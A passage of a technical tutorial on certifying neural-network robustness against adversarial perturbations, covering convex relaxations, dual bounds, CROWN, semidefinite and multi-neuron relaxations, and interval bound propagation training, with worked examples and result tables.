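The training penalty pushes both the edges of the region and the decision boundary away from each training point. This enlarges the certified radius and makes it more likely to be exact. The penalty significantly improved provable robustness, especially when a combinatorial solver checked it. Certifying a radius of more than 0.5 at x = 0 requires a bound that remains valid after the left-hand unit switches on.

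## Convex outer approximation of reachable activations

A Lipschitz constant of 4 certifies the example network at x = 0 only up to a radius of 0.5, because the calculation applies the steepest slope everywhere. The convex relaxation of Wong and Kolter uses more of the network's structure by bounding how far each hidden unit can move when the attacker moves the input. It certifies the example network at every radius below 1.125, the true distance to the decision boundary.

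### The set an attacker can reach

Wong and Kolter use the term "adversarial polytope" for the set of outputs that an attacker can produce. The example network has only one output, so its hidden layer illustrates the idea better. The layer's two units output h₁ = ReLU(x + 0.5) and h₂ = ReLU(−x − 0.5). At x = −1 the pair (h₁, h₂) is (0, 0.5). It moves to (0, 0) as x rises to −0.5, and then to (1.5, 0) as x rises to 1. The reachable set is therefore two line segments that form an L.

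The L is not convex. The midpoint of its two ends, (0.75, 0.25), lies outside it because no input turns both units on at once. The smallest convex set that contains the L is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (0, 0.5) and (1.5, 0). The score gap, 2.5 − h₁ − 4h₂, is linear, so its minimum over the triangle is at a corner. Real inputs produce all three corners, so searching the triangle instead of the L gives the correct lowest gap, 0.5.

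In a large network, the reachable set has too many corners to list. Wong and Kolter therefore relax each ReLU separately to build a convex set that contains the reachable set.

### The triangle relaxation

Let a be the input to a ReLU, its pre-activation, and suppose that a always lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the unit is always on and its output h equals a. If u is at most 0, the unit is always off and h is 0. Neither case needs an approximation. A unit is unstable if l is negative and u is positive, and the relaxation replaces its equation h = max(0, a) with three inequalities:

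h ≥ 0, h ≥ a, h ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l).

When the input a to a ReLU lies between bounds l < 0 and u > 0, the convex relaxation is a triangle. Its two lower edges are the graph of the ReLU, and its upper edge is the straight line between the ends of that graph. No smaller convex set contains the graph. The triangle is tallest at a = 0, where the true output is 0 but the relaxation allows values up to −ul/(u − l). Ehlers used this triangle in 2017 as one step of an exact solver.

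In the example network with ε = 1, the pre-activations lie in [−0.5, 1.5] and [−1.5, 0.5], so both units are unstable. The slopes u/(u − l) of the upper edges are 0.75 and 0.25, which gives

h₁ ≤ 0.75(x + 1) and h₂ ≤ 0.25(1 − x).

Finding the lowest gap is now a linear program: minimise 2.5 − h₁ − 4h₂ subject to the triangle inequalities and −1 ≤ x ≤ 1. Larger activations lower the gap, so for any x the minimum puts both units on their upper edges. The relaxed gap there is

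2.5 − 0.75(x + 1) − (1 − x) = 0.75 + 0.25x,

and its lowest value is 0.5, at x = −1. This is also the true lowest gap.

The relaxed gap is much lower than the true gap in the middle of the region (0.625 versus 2.5 at x = −0.5). This does not change the minimum, because the minimum lies at an end of the interval, where each pre-activation equals its l or its u and the upper edge touches the ReLU.

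With more inputs, the units usually reach their bounds at different points, so at the worst input many pre-activations lie inside their intervals, where the triangle has slack. The maximum of two inputs is enough to show this, and Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, work it out. Let the score gap be 1.25 − max(x₁, x₂), with both inputs between 0 and 1. Since max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the network needs one unstable ReLU, with a pre-activation between −1 and 1. The true lowest gap is 0.25. The upper edge is (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, so the relaxed gap can fall to

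1.25 − (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2 = −0.25

at x₁ = x₂ = 1. The pre-activation there is 0, and the triangle lets the unit output 0.5 instead of 0. The relaxation fails to certify an input that is robust.

### A valid bound from any dual point

A linear program with a variable for every activation is too slow to solve for every image and every wrong class. Wong and Kolter avoid solving it by using its dual. A feasible dual point is a set of multipliers, one per constraint, with which one can add up the constraints so that all the variables cancel and only a lower bound on the objective remains. For the example network, take the upper edge of the first unit once, the upper edge of the second unit four times and the constraint x ≥ −1 a quarter of a time:

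2.5 − h₁ − 4h₂ ≥ 0.75 + 0.25x ≥ 0.5.

Each inequality holds at every point of the relaxed set, which includes every activation that a real input produces. Any other feasible multipliers also give a valid bound, though poorly chosen ones give a lower one. The certificate is therefore valid even if the multipliers are not optimal.

### The backward pass

Wong and Kolter show that a slightly modified version of backpropagation computes feasible multipliers. Start with the value −1 at the score gap and multiply by the transposed weights, one layer at a time. If v̂ is the value that arrives at a hidden unit, the value v that the unit passes on is

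- v̂ if the unit is always on;
- 0 if it is always off;
- v̂ u/(u − l) if it is unstable and v̂ is positive;
- αv̂ if it is unstable and v̂ is negative, for any α between 0 and 1.

A positive v̂ means that the unit's output lowers the gap, so the bound needs the upper edge of the triangle. A negative v̂ means that the output raises the gap, so the bound needs a line below the ReLU, and αa is such a line for every α between 0 and 1. With v̂₁ for the vector that arrives at the input, b for the biases, and v for the value at the layer each bias belongs to, the bound is

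J = −Σ v·b − x·v̂₁ − ε‖v̂₁‖₁ + Σ l max(0, v),

where the last sum covers the unstable units. The first two terms are the value of a linear function at x. The third subtracts the most that the attacker can change this function, as in the linear classifier, and the fourth pays for the height of the upper edges.

In the example network, the output weights −1 and −4 give the values 1 and 4 at the hidden units. Multiplying these by the slopes 0.75 and 0.25 gives 0.75 and 1. The first-layer weights 1 and −1 then give v̂₁ = 0.75 − 1 = −0.25. The output bias is 2.5, and the hidden-unit biases are 0.5 and −0.5.

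| Term | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Biases | 2.5 − (0.75 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5) | 2.625 |
| Input | 0 × 0.25 | 0 |
| Radius | −1 × 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Unstable units | −0.5 × 0.75 − 1.5 × 1 | −1.875 |
| Bound J | | 0.5 |

At x = 0, ordinary backpropagation uses a factor of 1 for the right-hand unit, which is on, and 0 for the left-hand unit, which is off. The gradient is therefore −1, so FGSM moves to the right. The dual pass gives the left-hand unit a factor of 0.25 because some allowed input could switch it on. The resulting line, 0.75 + 0.25x, decreases to the left, towards the true worst point.

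### The fixed slope and CROWN

The slope α of the lower line is a free parameter, but optimizing it would take time. Wong and Kolter set it to u/(u − l), which makes the lower line parallel to the upper edge. In the backward pass, an unstable unit then multiplies positive and negative values by the same factor, so the whole pass is linear.

This choice can loosen the bound. In the example network, it makes no difference to the lowest gap, because both values that reach the hidden units are positive. An upper bound on the gap, however, depends on the lower lines h₁ ≥ α₁(x + 0.5) and h₂ ≥ −α₂(x + 0.5):

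gap ≤ 2.5 + (4α₂ − α₁)(x + 0.5).

The right-hand side is at most 2.875 with the fixed slopes 0.75 and 0.25, 2.5 with both slopes at 0, and 7 with both at 1. All three are valid upper bounds, and 2.5 is the true maximum.

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows that several verifiers differ mainly in the lines they choose to bound each activation. Fast-Lin uses parallel lines, which amounts to the same calculation as the fixed slope. CROWN (Zhang and others, 2018) chooses the lower slope adaptively and gets better verification results than Fast-Lin. It works backward from the output, replacing each activation with a line above or below it, depending on the sign of its weight, until a linear function of the input bounds the gap. DeepPoly, a similar method, also lets the two lines have different slopes.

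### Bounds on the hidden units

Each triangle depends on the bounds l and u. In the first layer, the exact bounds on a pre-activation are w·x + b ± ε‖w‖₁. For a unit in a deeper layer, Wong and Kolter treat the pre-activation as the network's output and run the dual calculation twice, once for each bound. The bounds on each layer define its triangles, which Wong and Kolter then use to bound the next layer.

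Slack therefore accumulates with depth. Suppose the score gap m of the example network were the input to a further unit, ReLU(m − 2.6). The true range of its pre-activation is −2.1 to −0.1, so the unit is always off. But the fixed slopes give an upper bound of 2.875 − 2.6 = 0.275, so the method has to treat the unit as unstable, and the relaxed set contains positive outputs of up to 0.275 that no input can produce.

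Simpler methods accumulate much more slack. Wong and Kolter examined a random network with four hidden layers of 100 units, whose first output could vary only between 1.81 and 1.85. Their convex set followed this range closely, while passing separate intervals through the layers, the idea behind interval bound propagation, gave a range of −11.68 to 13.47. For larger radii, the convex set also became much larger than the reachable set, because more units were unstable and their triangles were taller.

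### From score gaps to a certified loss

With K classes, the backward pass starts from K − 1 differences between logits instead of one gap, and returns a lower bound J_i on z_y − z_i for each wrong class i. Putting these numbers into the cross-entropy gives the certified loss, an upper bound on the worst-case loss:

log(1 + Σ over i ≠ y of exp(−J_i)).

In the example network, the certified loss is log(1 + exp(−0.5)) = 0.474, the same as the true worst-case loss, while the loss based on the Lipschitz constant is 2.13.

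With more than two classes, the certified loss can exceed the true worst-case loss even if every J_i is exact, because the attacker may need a different input for each wrong class. Suppose the differences for two wrong classes are 2 − x and 2 + x, with x between −1 and 1. Each can fall to 1, but not both at once. The true worst-case loss is 0.349, and the certified loss is 0.551. This gap doesn't affect the certificate, which only requires every J_i to be positive.

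The whole calculation, including l and u, is differentiable, so training can minimise the certified loss with the usual gradient methods. Training can also tighten the bound. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) point out in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* that an upper bound is disproportionately high at parameters where it is loose, so an optimiser tends to avoid them.

### The first certified networks

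Wong and Kolter trained a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers on MNIST, with ε = 0.1. They used the same design for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, and for SVHN. For HAR, a dataset of human activities recorded by sensors, they used one hidden layer of 500 units. The certified error in the table is the share of test inputs without a certificate.

| Dataset and radius | Training | Clean error | Error under PGD | Certified error |
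|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Ordinary | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Certified loss | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Ordinary | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Certified loss | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| HAR, 0.05 | Ordinary | 4.95% | 63.82% | 81.56% |
| HAR, 0.05 | Certified loss | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | Ordinary | 16.01% | 83.43% | 100% |
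| SVHN, 0.01 | Certified loss | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

The true robust error of the MNIST network lies between 4.11% and 5.82%, so the upper bound is nearly tight. The abstract rounds this bound to less than 5.8%. It was a large advance at the time, when the only comparable guarantee was an error of at most 35%. The loss in clean accuracy depends on the task, and on Fashion-MNIST the clean error more than doubled.

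The same bound is almost uninformative for the ordinary networks, and the difference comes from the unstable units. After training on the certified loss, only a small share of the units in each layer of the MNIST network were unstable, and about 90% of those in the third layer were always off. Many convolutional filters had also shrunk to zero, leaving a network that the relaxation describes well. On HAR, the certified error stayed within about 0.6 points of the error under FGSM for every radius from 0.05 to 1, although that network has only one hidden layer, so little slack can accumulate.

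A certificate can also help detect attacks when the true label is unknown. If the bound proves that every input within ε of a test image gets the same prediction, the test image cannot be an adversarial copy of a correctly classified image within that radius. A system that flags every image without such a proof catches all attacks of this kind, but it also flags some harmless images.

### The cost of the bounds

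Training the MNIST network took about five hours on one GPU, between 100 and 1,000 times as long as ordinary training. The bounds require ‖v̂₁‖₁ for every hidden unit. Wong and Kolter compute these norms by passing one vector per input coordinate through the network, plus one vector for each unstable unit, starting at that unit's layer. They call this calculation completely infeasible for ImageNet.

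They suggested random projections as one way to reduce the cost, since these can estimate the l1 norm of a vector v without computing every entry. If the entries of r are independent draws from the standard Cauchy distribution, r·v has a Cauchy distribution with scale ‖v‖₁, so the median of |r·v| over many draws estimates the norm. A few dozen random vectors can then replace thousands of coordinate vectors. The estimate can guide training, but it can fall below the true norm, so a certificate still needs the exact value. *Scaling Provable Adversarial Defenses* (Wong, Schmidt, Metzen and Kolter, 2018) addresses larger networks and also covers networks with skip connections.

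### A semidefinite relaxation

Raghunathan and colleagues had produced the 35% guarantee with a different convex relaxation, for networks with one hidden layer. Their starting point is close to a gradient penalty, but it uses the largest gradient in the whole region instead of the gradient at x:

lowest gap ≥ m(x) − ε max over x′ in B(x) of ‖∇m(x′)‖₁.

This holds because the change in the gap from x to any other point is the integral of the gap's slope along the line between them.

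With first-layer weights W and output weights q, the gradient is Wᵀ diag(q) s, where s lists the slope of each hidden unit, between 0 and 1. Raghunathan and colleagues let these slopes vary freely, even in combinations that no input produces. The l1 norm of a vector is its largest dot product with any vector t whose entries lie between −1 and 1, so maximising the gradient's l1 norm means maximising tᵀWᵀ diag(q) s over t and s. This quadratic problem is similar to MAXCUT, the NP-hard problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them.

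The remedy comes from a well-known approximation to MAXCUT. The number 1, the entries of t and the rescaled entries of s form a single vector p. The objective is linear in the products of p's entries, which make up the matrix ppᵀ. This matrix is positive semidefinite (it has no negative eigenvalues), and its diagonal entries are at most 1. Maximising the objective over all matrices with these two properties is a semidefinite program, which is convex, and its maximum is at least as large as the original one.

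As with the linear program, any dual point gives a valid bound. The dual here is

D λ⁺(M − diag(c)) + Σ_j max(0, c_j),

where M is a matrix built from the weights, D is its number of rows, and λ⁺ is the largest eigenvalue, or 0 if all are negative. The numbers c_j are free, so training adjusts them together with the weights, and each step needs only one leading eigenvector per pair of classes.

Because the semidefinite program does not involve x, one solution works for every image, but the bound is looser. On the example network, the slope of the gap is −s₁ + 4s₂, which has a maximum absolute value of 4. The program returns exactly 4, so the lower bound on the gap at ε = 1 is 2 − 4 = −2. The triangles gave 0.5 because their intervals are specific to the region around x.

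On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the semidefinite method of Raghunathan and colleagues gave a clean error of 4.2% and a certified error of 35%. Wong and Kolter's certified error of 5.82% is lower partly because they used a deeper convolutional network, which the semidefinite method could not handle. On the smaller networks that Raghunathan and colleagues used, Wong and Kolter obtained a lower certified error but a higher clean error, and they describe the two bounds as complementary.

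### The limit on relaxing one unit at a time

The fixed-slope calculation gives up some accuracy for speed. Salman and colleagues show that there is a limit to how much of that accuracy a better solver can recover, which they call the convex relaxation barrier. The triangle is the best convex relaxation of a single ReLU, so no method of this type can give a better bound than the exact solution of the linear program with the tightest l and u that the same method can provide. Working with the dual does not avoid this limit, because they prove that even the dual of the original, non-convex problem has the same optimum as the relaxed one.

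They then measured how far the barrier is from the exact answer, which took more than 22 years of processor time, spread over 1,000 machines. The table gives some of their results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 units. PGD gives a lower bound on the true robust error, and the other three columns are upper bounds.

| Training | ε | PGD | Exact solver | Full linear program | Fixed-slope dual |
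|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 15.86% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Certified loss | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| Certified loss | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

For the network trained with PGD, fully solving the linear program lowers the bound by about 10 points, but the bound is still at least 27 points above the true error. That gap is probably larger, because the exact solver reached its one-hour time limit on the first two networks and left some images undecided. For the network trained on the certified loss at 0.1, the gap is less than 3 points.

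Results for distance to the decision boundary were similar. On ten MNIST images, the shortest perturbation PGD found was between 1.5 and 5 times as large as the certified radius for networks with ordinary or PGD training, and less than 1.5 times as large for networks trained on the certified loss. On ten CIFAR-10 images, it was between 1.5 and 2 times as large for all the networks.

The barrier therefore matters most for verifying networks trained without the relaxation. Salman and colleagues caution that it need not limit certified training, since training can adapt a network to the bound used, and even the much looser interval bounds had produced state-of-the-art certified accuracy.

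### Constraints that join several units

The barrier applies to methods that relax each ReLU using only its own pre-activation. In the example with max(x₁, x₂), the triangle depends only on the difference x₁ − x₂. But since both inputs lie between 0 and 1, two further inequalities hold:

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ x₁ and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂.

Adding x₂ to both sides of the second inequality gives max(x₁, x₂) ≤ 1. The lowest gap is then 0.25, which is exact, and the input is certified.

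*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) uses a tighter relaxation of this kind for single neurons. Its fast propagation algorithm surpasses the strongest algorithm subject to the barrier. Without such constraints, rewriting the network would not help, because *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) proves that the triangle relaxation cannot give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes the maximum of two inputs. For functions of one input, the same paper shows that the triangle relaxation can be exact for suitable networks that compute convex piecewise linear functions, and that multi-neuron relaxations can be exact for all piecewise linear functions.

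A multi-neuron relaxation adds inequalities that involve the outputs of several units. The first such relaxation, k-ReLU, jointly relaxes up to k unstable units in a layer. With only one unstable unit, as in the example with the maximum, it reduces to the triangle relaxation. Mao and colleagues therefore study stronger versions that also include stable units.

They prove that even the strongest version, which finds the smallest convex set for each whole layer, is inexact for some networks. For the hidden layer of the example network, this set contains the point (0.75, 0.25), which no input reaches. Suppose the following layers compute |h₁ − 0.75| + |h₂ − 0.25|. The minimum is 0.25 on the L but 0 on the triangle, and scaling up the output weights makes this error arbitrarily large. Relaxing several layers together does not remove the problem in general, because one can insert layers that copy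 their input until the relaxation no longer spans the critical part. Only a relaxation that covers the entire network at once is always exact.

Multi-neuron relaxations still have two theoretical advantages. First, for every piecewise linear function, there is a ReLU network that computes it and that these relaxations can bound exactly. Second, in the worst case, branch and bound needs no more subproblems with multi-neuron relaxations than with single-neuron ones, and in one constructed example it needs exponentially fewer. Mao and colleagues do not turn these results into a practical verifier, and each multi-neuron bound takes longer to compute than a single-neuron bound.

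*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) limits computation by adding joint constraints for only two or three units, all in the same layer. A branching heuristic picks the units whose single-neuron bounds seem to lose the most precision. If each unit's coefficient in a constraint is −1, 0 or 1, and at least two coefficients are nonzero, there are 4 combinations for two units, 20 for three and 72 for four, so larger groups quickly require much more computation. In a small worked example, DeepPoly gives a lower bound of −0.15 on the network's output, while the joint constraints raise this bound to 0.1 and prove that the output stays positive.

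Shmuel and Katz tested the method in Marabou, a complete verifier, on 344 robustness questions about fully connected MNIST networks, with a limit of 235 minutes for each:

| Initial bounds | Questions solved | Average time per solved question |
|---|---|---|
| Single-neuron (DeepPoly) | 202 | 751 seconds |
| Joint constraints for a few units | 301 | 619 seconds |
| Joint constraints for nearly all units | 94 | 4,622 seconds |

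Most of the improvement came from one network with eight layers of 100 units, where the partial method solved 98 questions, DeepPoly solved 33 and the full method solved none. The full method did best on one small network, where it solved all 36 questions and the partial method solved 29. DeepPoly alone was faster on many easy questions. The networks are small and the comparison covers only methods within a single verifier, so it does not show how the partial method would compare with other verifiers or perform on larger images.

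Mao and colleagues suggest that training on multi-neuron bounds may work better than training on single-neuron ones, but leave this to future work. Speed is an obstacle, because training would have to compute the joint constraints for every image in every epoch. Shmuel and Katz compute theirs only once per verification query, before any branching, because repeating the calculation would take too long.

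## Interval bounds and why looser bounds can train better

Joint constraints make a relaxation tighter, but training with tighter bounds has often produced less robust networks. As of *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026), the best certified training methods for the maximum norm still relied on interval bound propagation (IBP), one of the loosest bounds in use.

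### The interval recursion

IBP keeps a lower and an upper bound for every unit and computes each layer's bounds from those of the layer before. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each box of activations by its centre μ and its radius r. At the input, μ is the image x, and every entry of r is ε. A linear layer with weights W and biases b produces

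μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For a single unit in the first layer, r′ is ε‖w‖₁, as in the linear classifier. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so its output lies between l = ReLU(μ′ − r′) and u = ReLU(μ′ + r′). The next layer starts from the centre (u + l)/2 and the radius (u − l)/2.

Each linear layer needs two matrix products instead of one, so computing the bounds takes about as long as two forward passes. On a small MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues timed one epoch at 1.5 seconds for ordinary training, 3.5 seconds for IBP, 8.5 seconds for PGD training with seven steps, and two minutes for the dual bound of Wong and Kolter with random projections.

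On the example network with x = 0 and ε = 1, the recursion gives these values:

| Quantity | Centre | Radius | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input x | 0 | 1 | [−1, 1] |
| x + 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | [−0.5, 1.5] |
| −x − 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | [−1.5, 0.5] |
| h₁ | 0.75 | 0.75 | [0, 1.5] |
| h₂ | 0.25 | 0.25 | [0, 0.5] |
| Score gap 2.5 − h₁ − 4h₂ | 0.75 | 1.75 | [−1.0, 2.5] |

IBP gives a lower bound of −1.0 on the gap, so it does not certify this input. The dual method certifies it with a lower bound of 0.5. The certified loss under IBP is log(1 + exp(1)) = 1.313, while the true worst-case loss is 0.474.

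All of the error comes from the last row, because the intervals for h₁ and h₂ are exact. The first unit reaches 1.5 only at x = 1 and the second reaches 0.5 only at x = −1, but IBP treats the units as independent and subtracts both maxima. It uses the whole rectangle of pairs (h₁, h₂), including the corner (1.5, 0.5), which lies outside the triangle around the reachable pairs. For radii of 0.5 or more, the IBP bound on the gap is 4 − 5ε, so IBP certifies every radius below 0.8, compared with 1.125 for the dual method and 0.5 for the Lipschitz constant.

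IBP's upper bound on the gap, however, is the tightest of the three. It gives 2.5, which is exact, while the fixed-slope dual gives 2.875 and CROWN, which would choose lower slopes of 1 and 0 here, gives 3.0. If the gap feeds another unit, ReLU(m − 2.6), IBP proves that this unit is always off, while the other two methods must treat it as unstable.

### The IBP loss

For the certified loss, Gowal and colleagues use the lower bound of the true class's logit and the upper bounds of all the others. They tighten the result by merging the last linear layer with the subtraction of logits. Suppose the example network's true logit is 2.5 + h₁ and its wrong logit is 2h₁ + 4h₂. Separate intervals would bound the first below by 2.5 and the second above by 5, so the lower bound on the gap would be −2.5. Subtracting the weights first cancels the shared h₁ and gives −1.0 again. In one test with a small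 MNIST network, this step lowered the certified error by 3.9 points.

The training loss mixes the result with the clean loss:

κL(x) + (1 − κ)L_IBP(x, ε).

With κ = 1/2, the example network has a loss of (0.127 + 1.313)/2 = 0.72.

### Getting the training started

At the start of training, the intervals of a deep network are so wide that they carry almost no information. Suppose a layer has n inputs and independent normal weights with standard deviation √(2/n), a common choice. The average absolute weight is then 2/√(πn), so the layer multiplies the radius by about 2√(n/π). The ReLU halves the radius of an interval centred on zero. Together they multiply it by √(n/π), which is 5.6 for n = 100, and four such layers multiply it by about 1,000.

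Gowal and colleagues avoid this problem by growing the region slowly. They begin with ε = 0, where every interval is a single point and the IBP loss equals the clean loss. After a warm-up period, they raise ε linearly to its target while lowering κ from 1 to 0.5 or 0. On MNIST with a radius of 0.4, no network trained successfully without the gradual increase in ε. The best of these networks reached 11.35% accuracy, the same as always guessing the digit 1. Training at a larger radius than the test radius also helped. The best MNIST networks for test radii of 0.2 and 0.3 were both trained at 0.4.

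The schedule is long, taking 3,200 epochs on CIFAR-10, with ε growing for half of them. Shi and colleagues shortened it in 2021 with several changes. *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of certified training by Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), reports that every later IBP method has adopted them. The first change is an initialisation that keeps the radius roughly constant from layer to layer. In the calculation above, a standard deviation of √(2π)/n does this, because the linear layer then doubles the radius and the ReLU halves it. For n = 100, the weights are about 0.025 instead of 0.14. The second change is a regulariser that controls which units are on, off or unstable while ε grows. Shi and colleagues also found that batch normalisation before every ReLU improves IBP training, perhaps because such small weights would otherwise shrink the ordinary signal as well as the intervals.

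CROWN-IBP, which Zhang, Chen and others introduced in 2020, uses a tighter bound during this early phase. It computes the intervals of the hidden units with IBP, then runs CROWN's backward pass only from the output instead of from every hidden unit. On the example network, the hidden intervals are exact, so CROWN-IBP returns the same 0.5 as the dual. As ε grows, training moves from this bound to plain IBP through the mixture

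β × (CROWN-IBP bound) + (1 − β) × (IBP bound),

with β falling from 1 to 0. A weighted average of two valid lower bounds is also valid. On the example network, β = 0.5 gives −0.25. A later technique called loss fusion bounds the loss itself instead of each logit difference, which removes a factor equal to the number of classes from the cost.

### Networks that fit their bound

With these schedules, IBP beat Wong and Kolter's dual bound on most benchmarks. Gowal and colleagues computed the certified errors below with a complete verifier, so that neither method would benefit from being tested with its own bound. When the verifier ran out of time, they used a linear program instead and counted an image as an error if the program could not certify it.

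| Dataset and radius | Clean error, dual | Clean error, IBP | Certified error, dual | Certified error, IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.08% | 1.06% | 3.01% | 2.23% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 13.52% | 1.66% | 26.92% | 8.05% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 18.10% | 14.82% | 37.96% | 37.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 36.01% | 29.84% | 49.96% | 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 71.03% | 50.51% | 79.21% | 67.96% |

Part of the advantage comes from scale, since Gowal and colleagues could train a network with 230,000 hidden units using IBP but could not run the dual method on one that large. They report that IBP also does better at equal size in every case except CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Wong and his co-authors had published a certified error of 46.11% at that radius, lower than either result in the table.

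The intervals were also much tighter after training. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, IBP alone proved an error of at most 8.21%, compared with 8.05% for the complete verifier. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the bounds were 68.44% and 67.96%. The gap was large only at 2/255, where they were 55.88% and 49.98%. Gowal and colleagues conclude that a network can adapt during training so that even a simple bound is tight.

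The same speed allowed them to train on ImageNet, with images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels and a radius of 1/255. The certified error was 93.87%, which is better than the 99.9% of random guessing, but the clean error was 84.04%, compared with 48.84% for ordinary training of the same network.

### The tightness puzzle

IBP's success conflicts with a simple argument for tight bounds:

1. A tighter relaxation gives a certified loss closer to the true worst-case loss, whatever the weights are.
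2. The best network that the tighter relaxation can certify is therefore at least as good as the best one that the looser relaxation can certify.
3. Training on a certified loss finds a network close to the best one for that loss.

If all three statements hold, training on the tighter relaxation should give higher certified accuracy. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) proves that the second statement follows from the first. The tighter relaxation certifies every input that the looser one certifies with the same weights. This holds for the weights with which the looser one certifies the most inputs, so the tighter one's own best weights must certify at least as many.

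They then trained the same networks on five bounds, including the fixed-slope bound of Wong and Kolter. The hBox bound uses intervals for unstable units but keeps the exact linear relation for units that are always on. CROWN-IBP does not switch to plain IBP here, so it uses its tighter bound until the end of training. They measured tightness on an ordinarily trained MNIST network by plotting the percentage of test images each bound certifies against the radius and taking the area under the curve. An area of 0.73 corresponds to an average certified radius of about 0.007. The other columns give certified accuracy after training, at a radius of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for SVHN and CIFAR-10.

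| Training bound | Tightness | MNIST, dense | MNIST, convolutional | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 74.0% | 86.8% | 28.9% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 57.0% | 83.7% | 23.6% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP throughout | 2.15 | 70.5% | 75.4% | 27.5% | 24.3% |
| Fixed slope | 3.00 | 64.2% | 69.8% | 24.5% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 57.3% | 70.2% | 23.4% | out of memory |

IBP, the loosest bound, has the best result in every column. Some of the differences are smaller than they look, because the two MNIST figures for IBP are the best of ten random seeds, while training with the other bounds took too much computation to repeat. The averages for IBP are 70.7% and 86.1%, so on the dense network it only matches CROWN-IBP.

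Looser bounds train better mainly at large radii. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, the fixed-slope bound did better than IBP on the dense network, with 92.5% against 89.5%, and slightly better on the convolutional one, with 94.9% against 94.6%. At 0.2, it was still ahead on the dense network but behind on the convolutional one. This fits the results on CIFAR-10, where the dual method was competitive at 2/255 and far behind at 8/255.

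For most of these pairs, the first statement of the argument is false, because a bound that is tighter on an ordinary network can be looser on a network trained on one of these bounds. Jovanović and colleagues tested this on the dense network trained on IBP at 0.3, where IBP certified 74.0% of the images, the fixed-slope bound 25.5% and CROWN 3.7%. On a network trained on the fixed-slope bound at 0.1, that bound certified 93.0% and IBP certified none.

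The exception is hBox, which is provably at least as tight as IBP for all weights. Training on hBox still gave lower certified accuracy than IBP on every network tested, by up to 17 points. The theorem concerns the best possible weights for a given set of inputs, so worse generalisation to test images could in principle explain the difference. More likely, the third statement is false, and gradient descent finds worse weights when the bound is tighter.

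### Jumps and sensitivity

Jovanović and colleagues attribute this failure to two properties of the loss. One is discontinuity, where a tiny change in a weight makes the bound jump. A network with one unit is enough to produce it. Let the input x lie between −1 and 1, let w be the only weight that training can change, and let the output be

1 + ReLU(x + w).

For w between −1 and 1, the lowest output is 1, because the attacker can turn the unit off. IBP finds this value exactly. CROWN bounds the unit from below by 0 if w ≤ 0, which gives a lower bound of 1 on the output, and by x + w if w > 0, which gives a lower bound of w. CROWN's output bound therefore drops from 1 to 0 as w rises past zero. At w = 0.1 the bound is 0.1 and its slope is +1, so gradient ascent on the bound raises w, even though lowering w by 0.1 would raise the bound to 1.

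The hBox bound jumps when a unit becomes always on, while the IBP and fixed-slope bounds change continuously. For example, the difference between two identical units ReLU(x + w) is always zero, but the hBox lower bound on it approaches −2 as w rises to 1, then jumps to 0.

The other property is sensitivity, which describes how complicated the bound becomes as a function of the weights. Jovanović and colleagues move the first layer's weights a distance δ along the gradient and write the final bounds as ratios of polynomials in δ. The sensitivity is the highest degree these polynomials can reach. It is 1 for IBP and hBox, whose bounds are piecewise linear in δ. The slope u/(u − l) makes the fixed-slope bound more complicated. In the network with one unit, this bound is (1 + w²)/2, which is already quadratic. In deeper networks, each layer multiplies the degree, and the limit is

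2 · 3^B · M^(B+1)

for layers of M units, where B is the number of ReLU layers after the first. With five linear layers of 100 units, B is 3 and the degree can reach 5.4 billion. The same limit holds for CROWN, and CROWN-IBP has a smaller but still very large one. Such functions can have many local optima in which gradient descent gets stuck.

By this classification, hBox, CROWN and CROWN-IBP have jumps, and CROWN, CROWN-IBP and the fixed-slope bound have high sensitivity. Only IBP has neither problem. However, with only five bounds and two yes-or-no properties, many other explanations could also fit. Sensitivity is also just an upper limit on the degree, and a polynomial of very high degree can still be almost linear if its higher coefficients are small. Jovanović and colleagues illustrate how gradient descent gets stuck using two tiny random networks, which they selected for showing the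 effect best.

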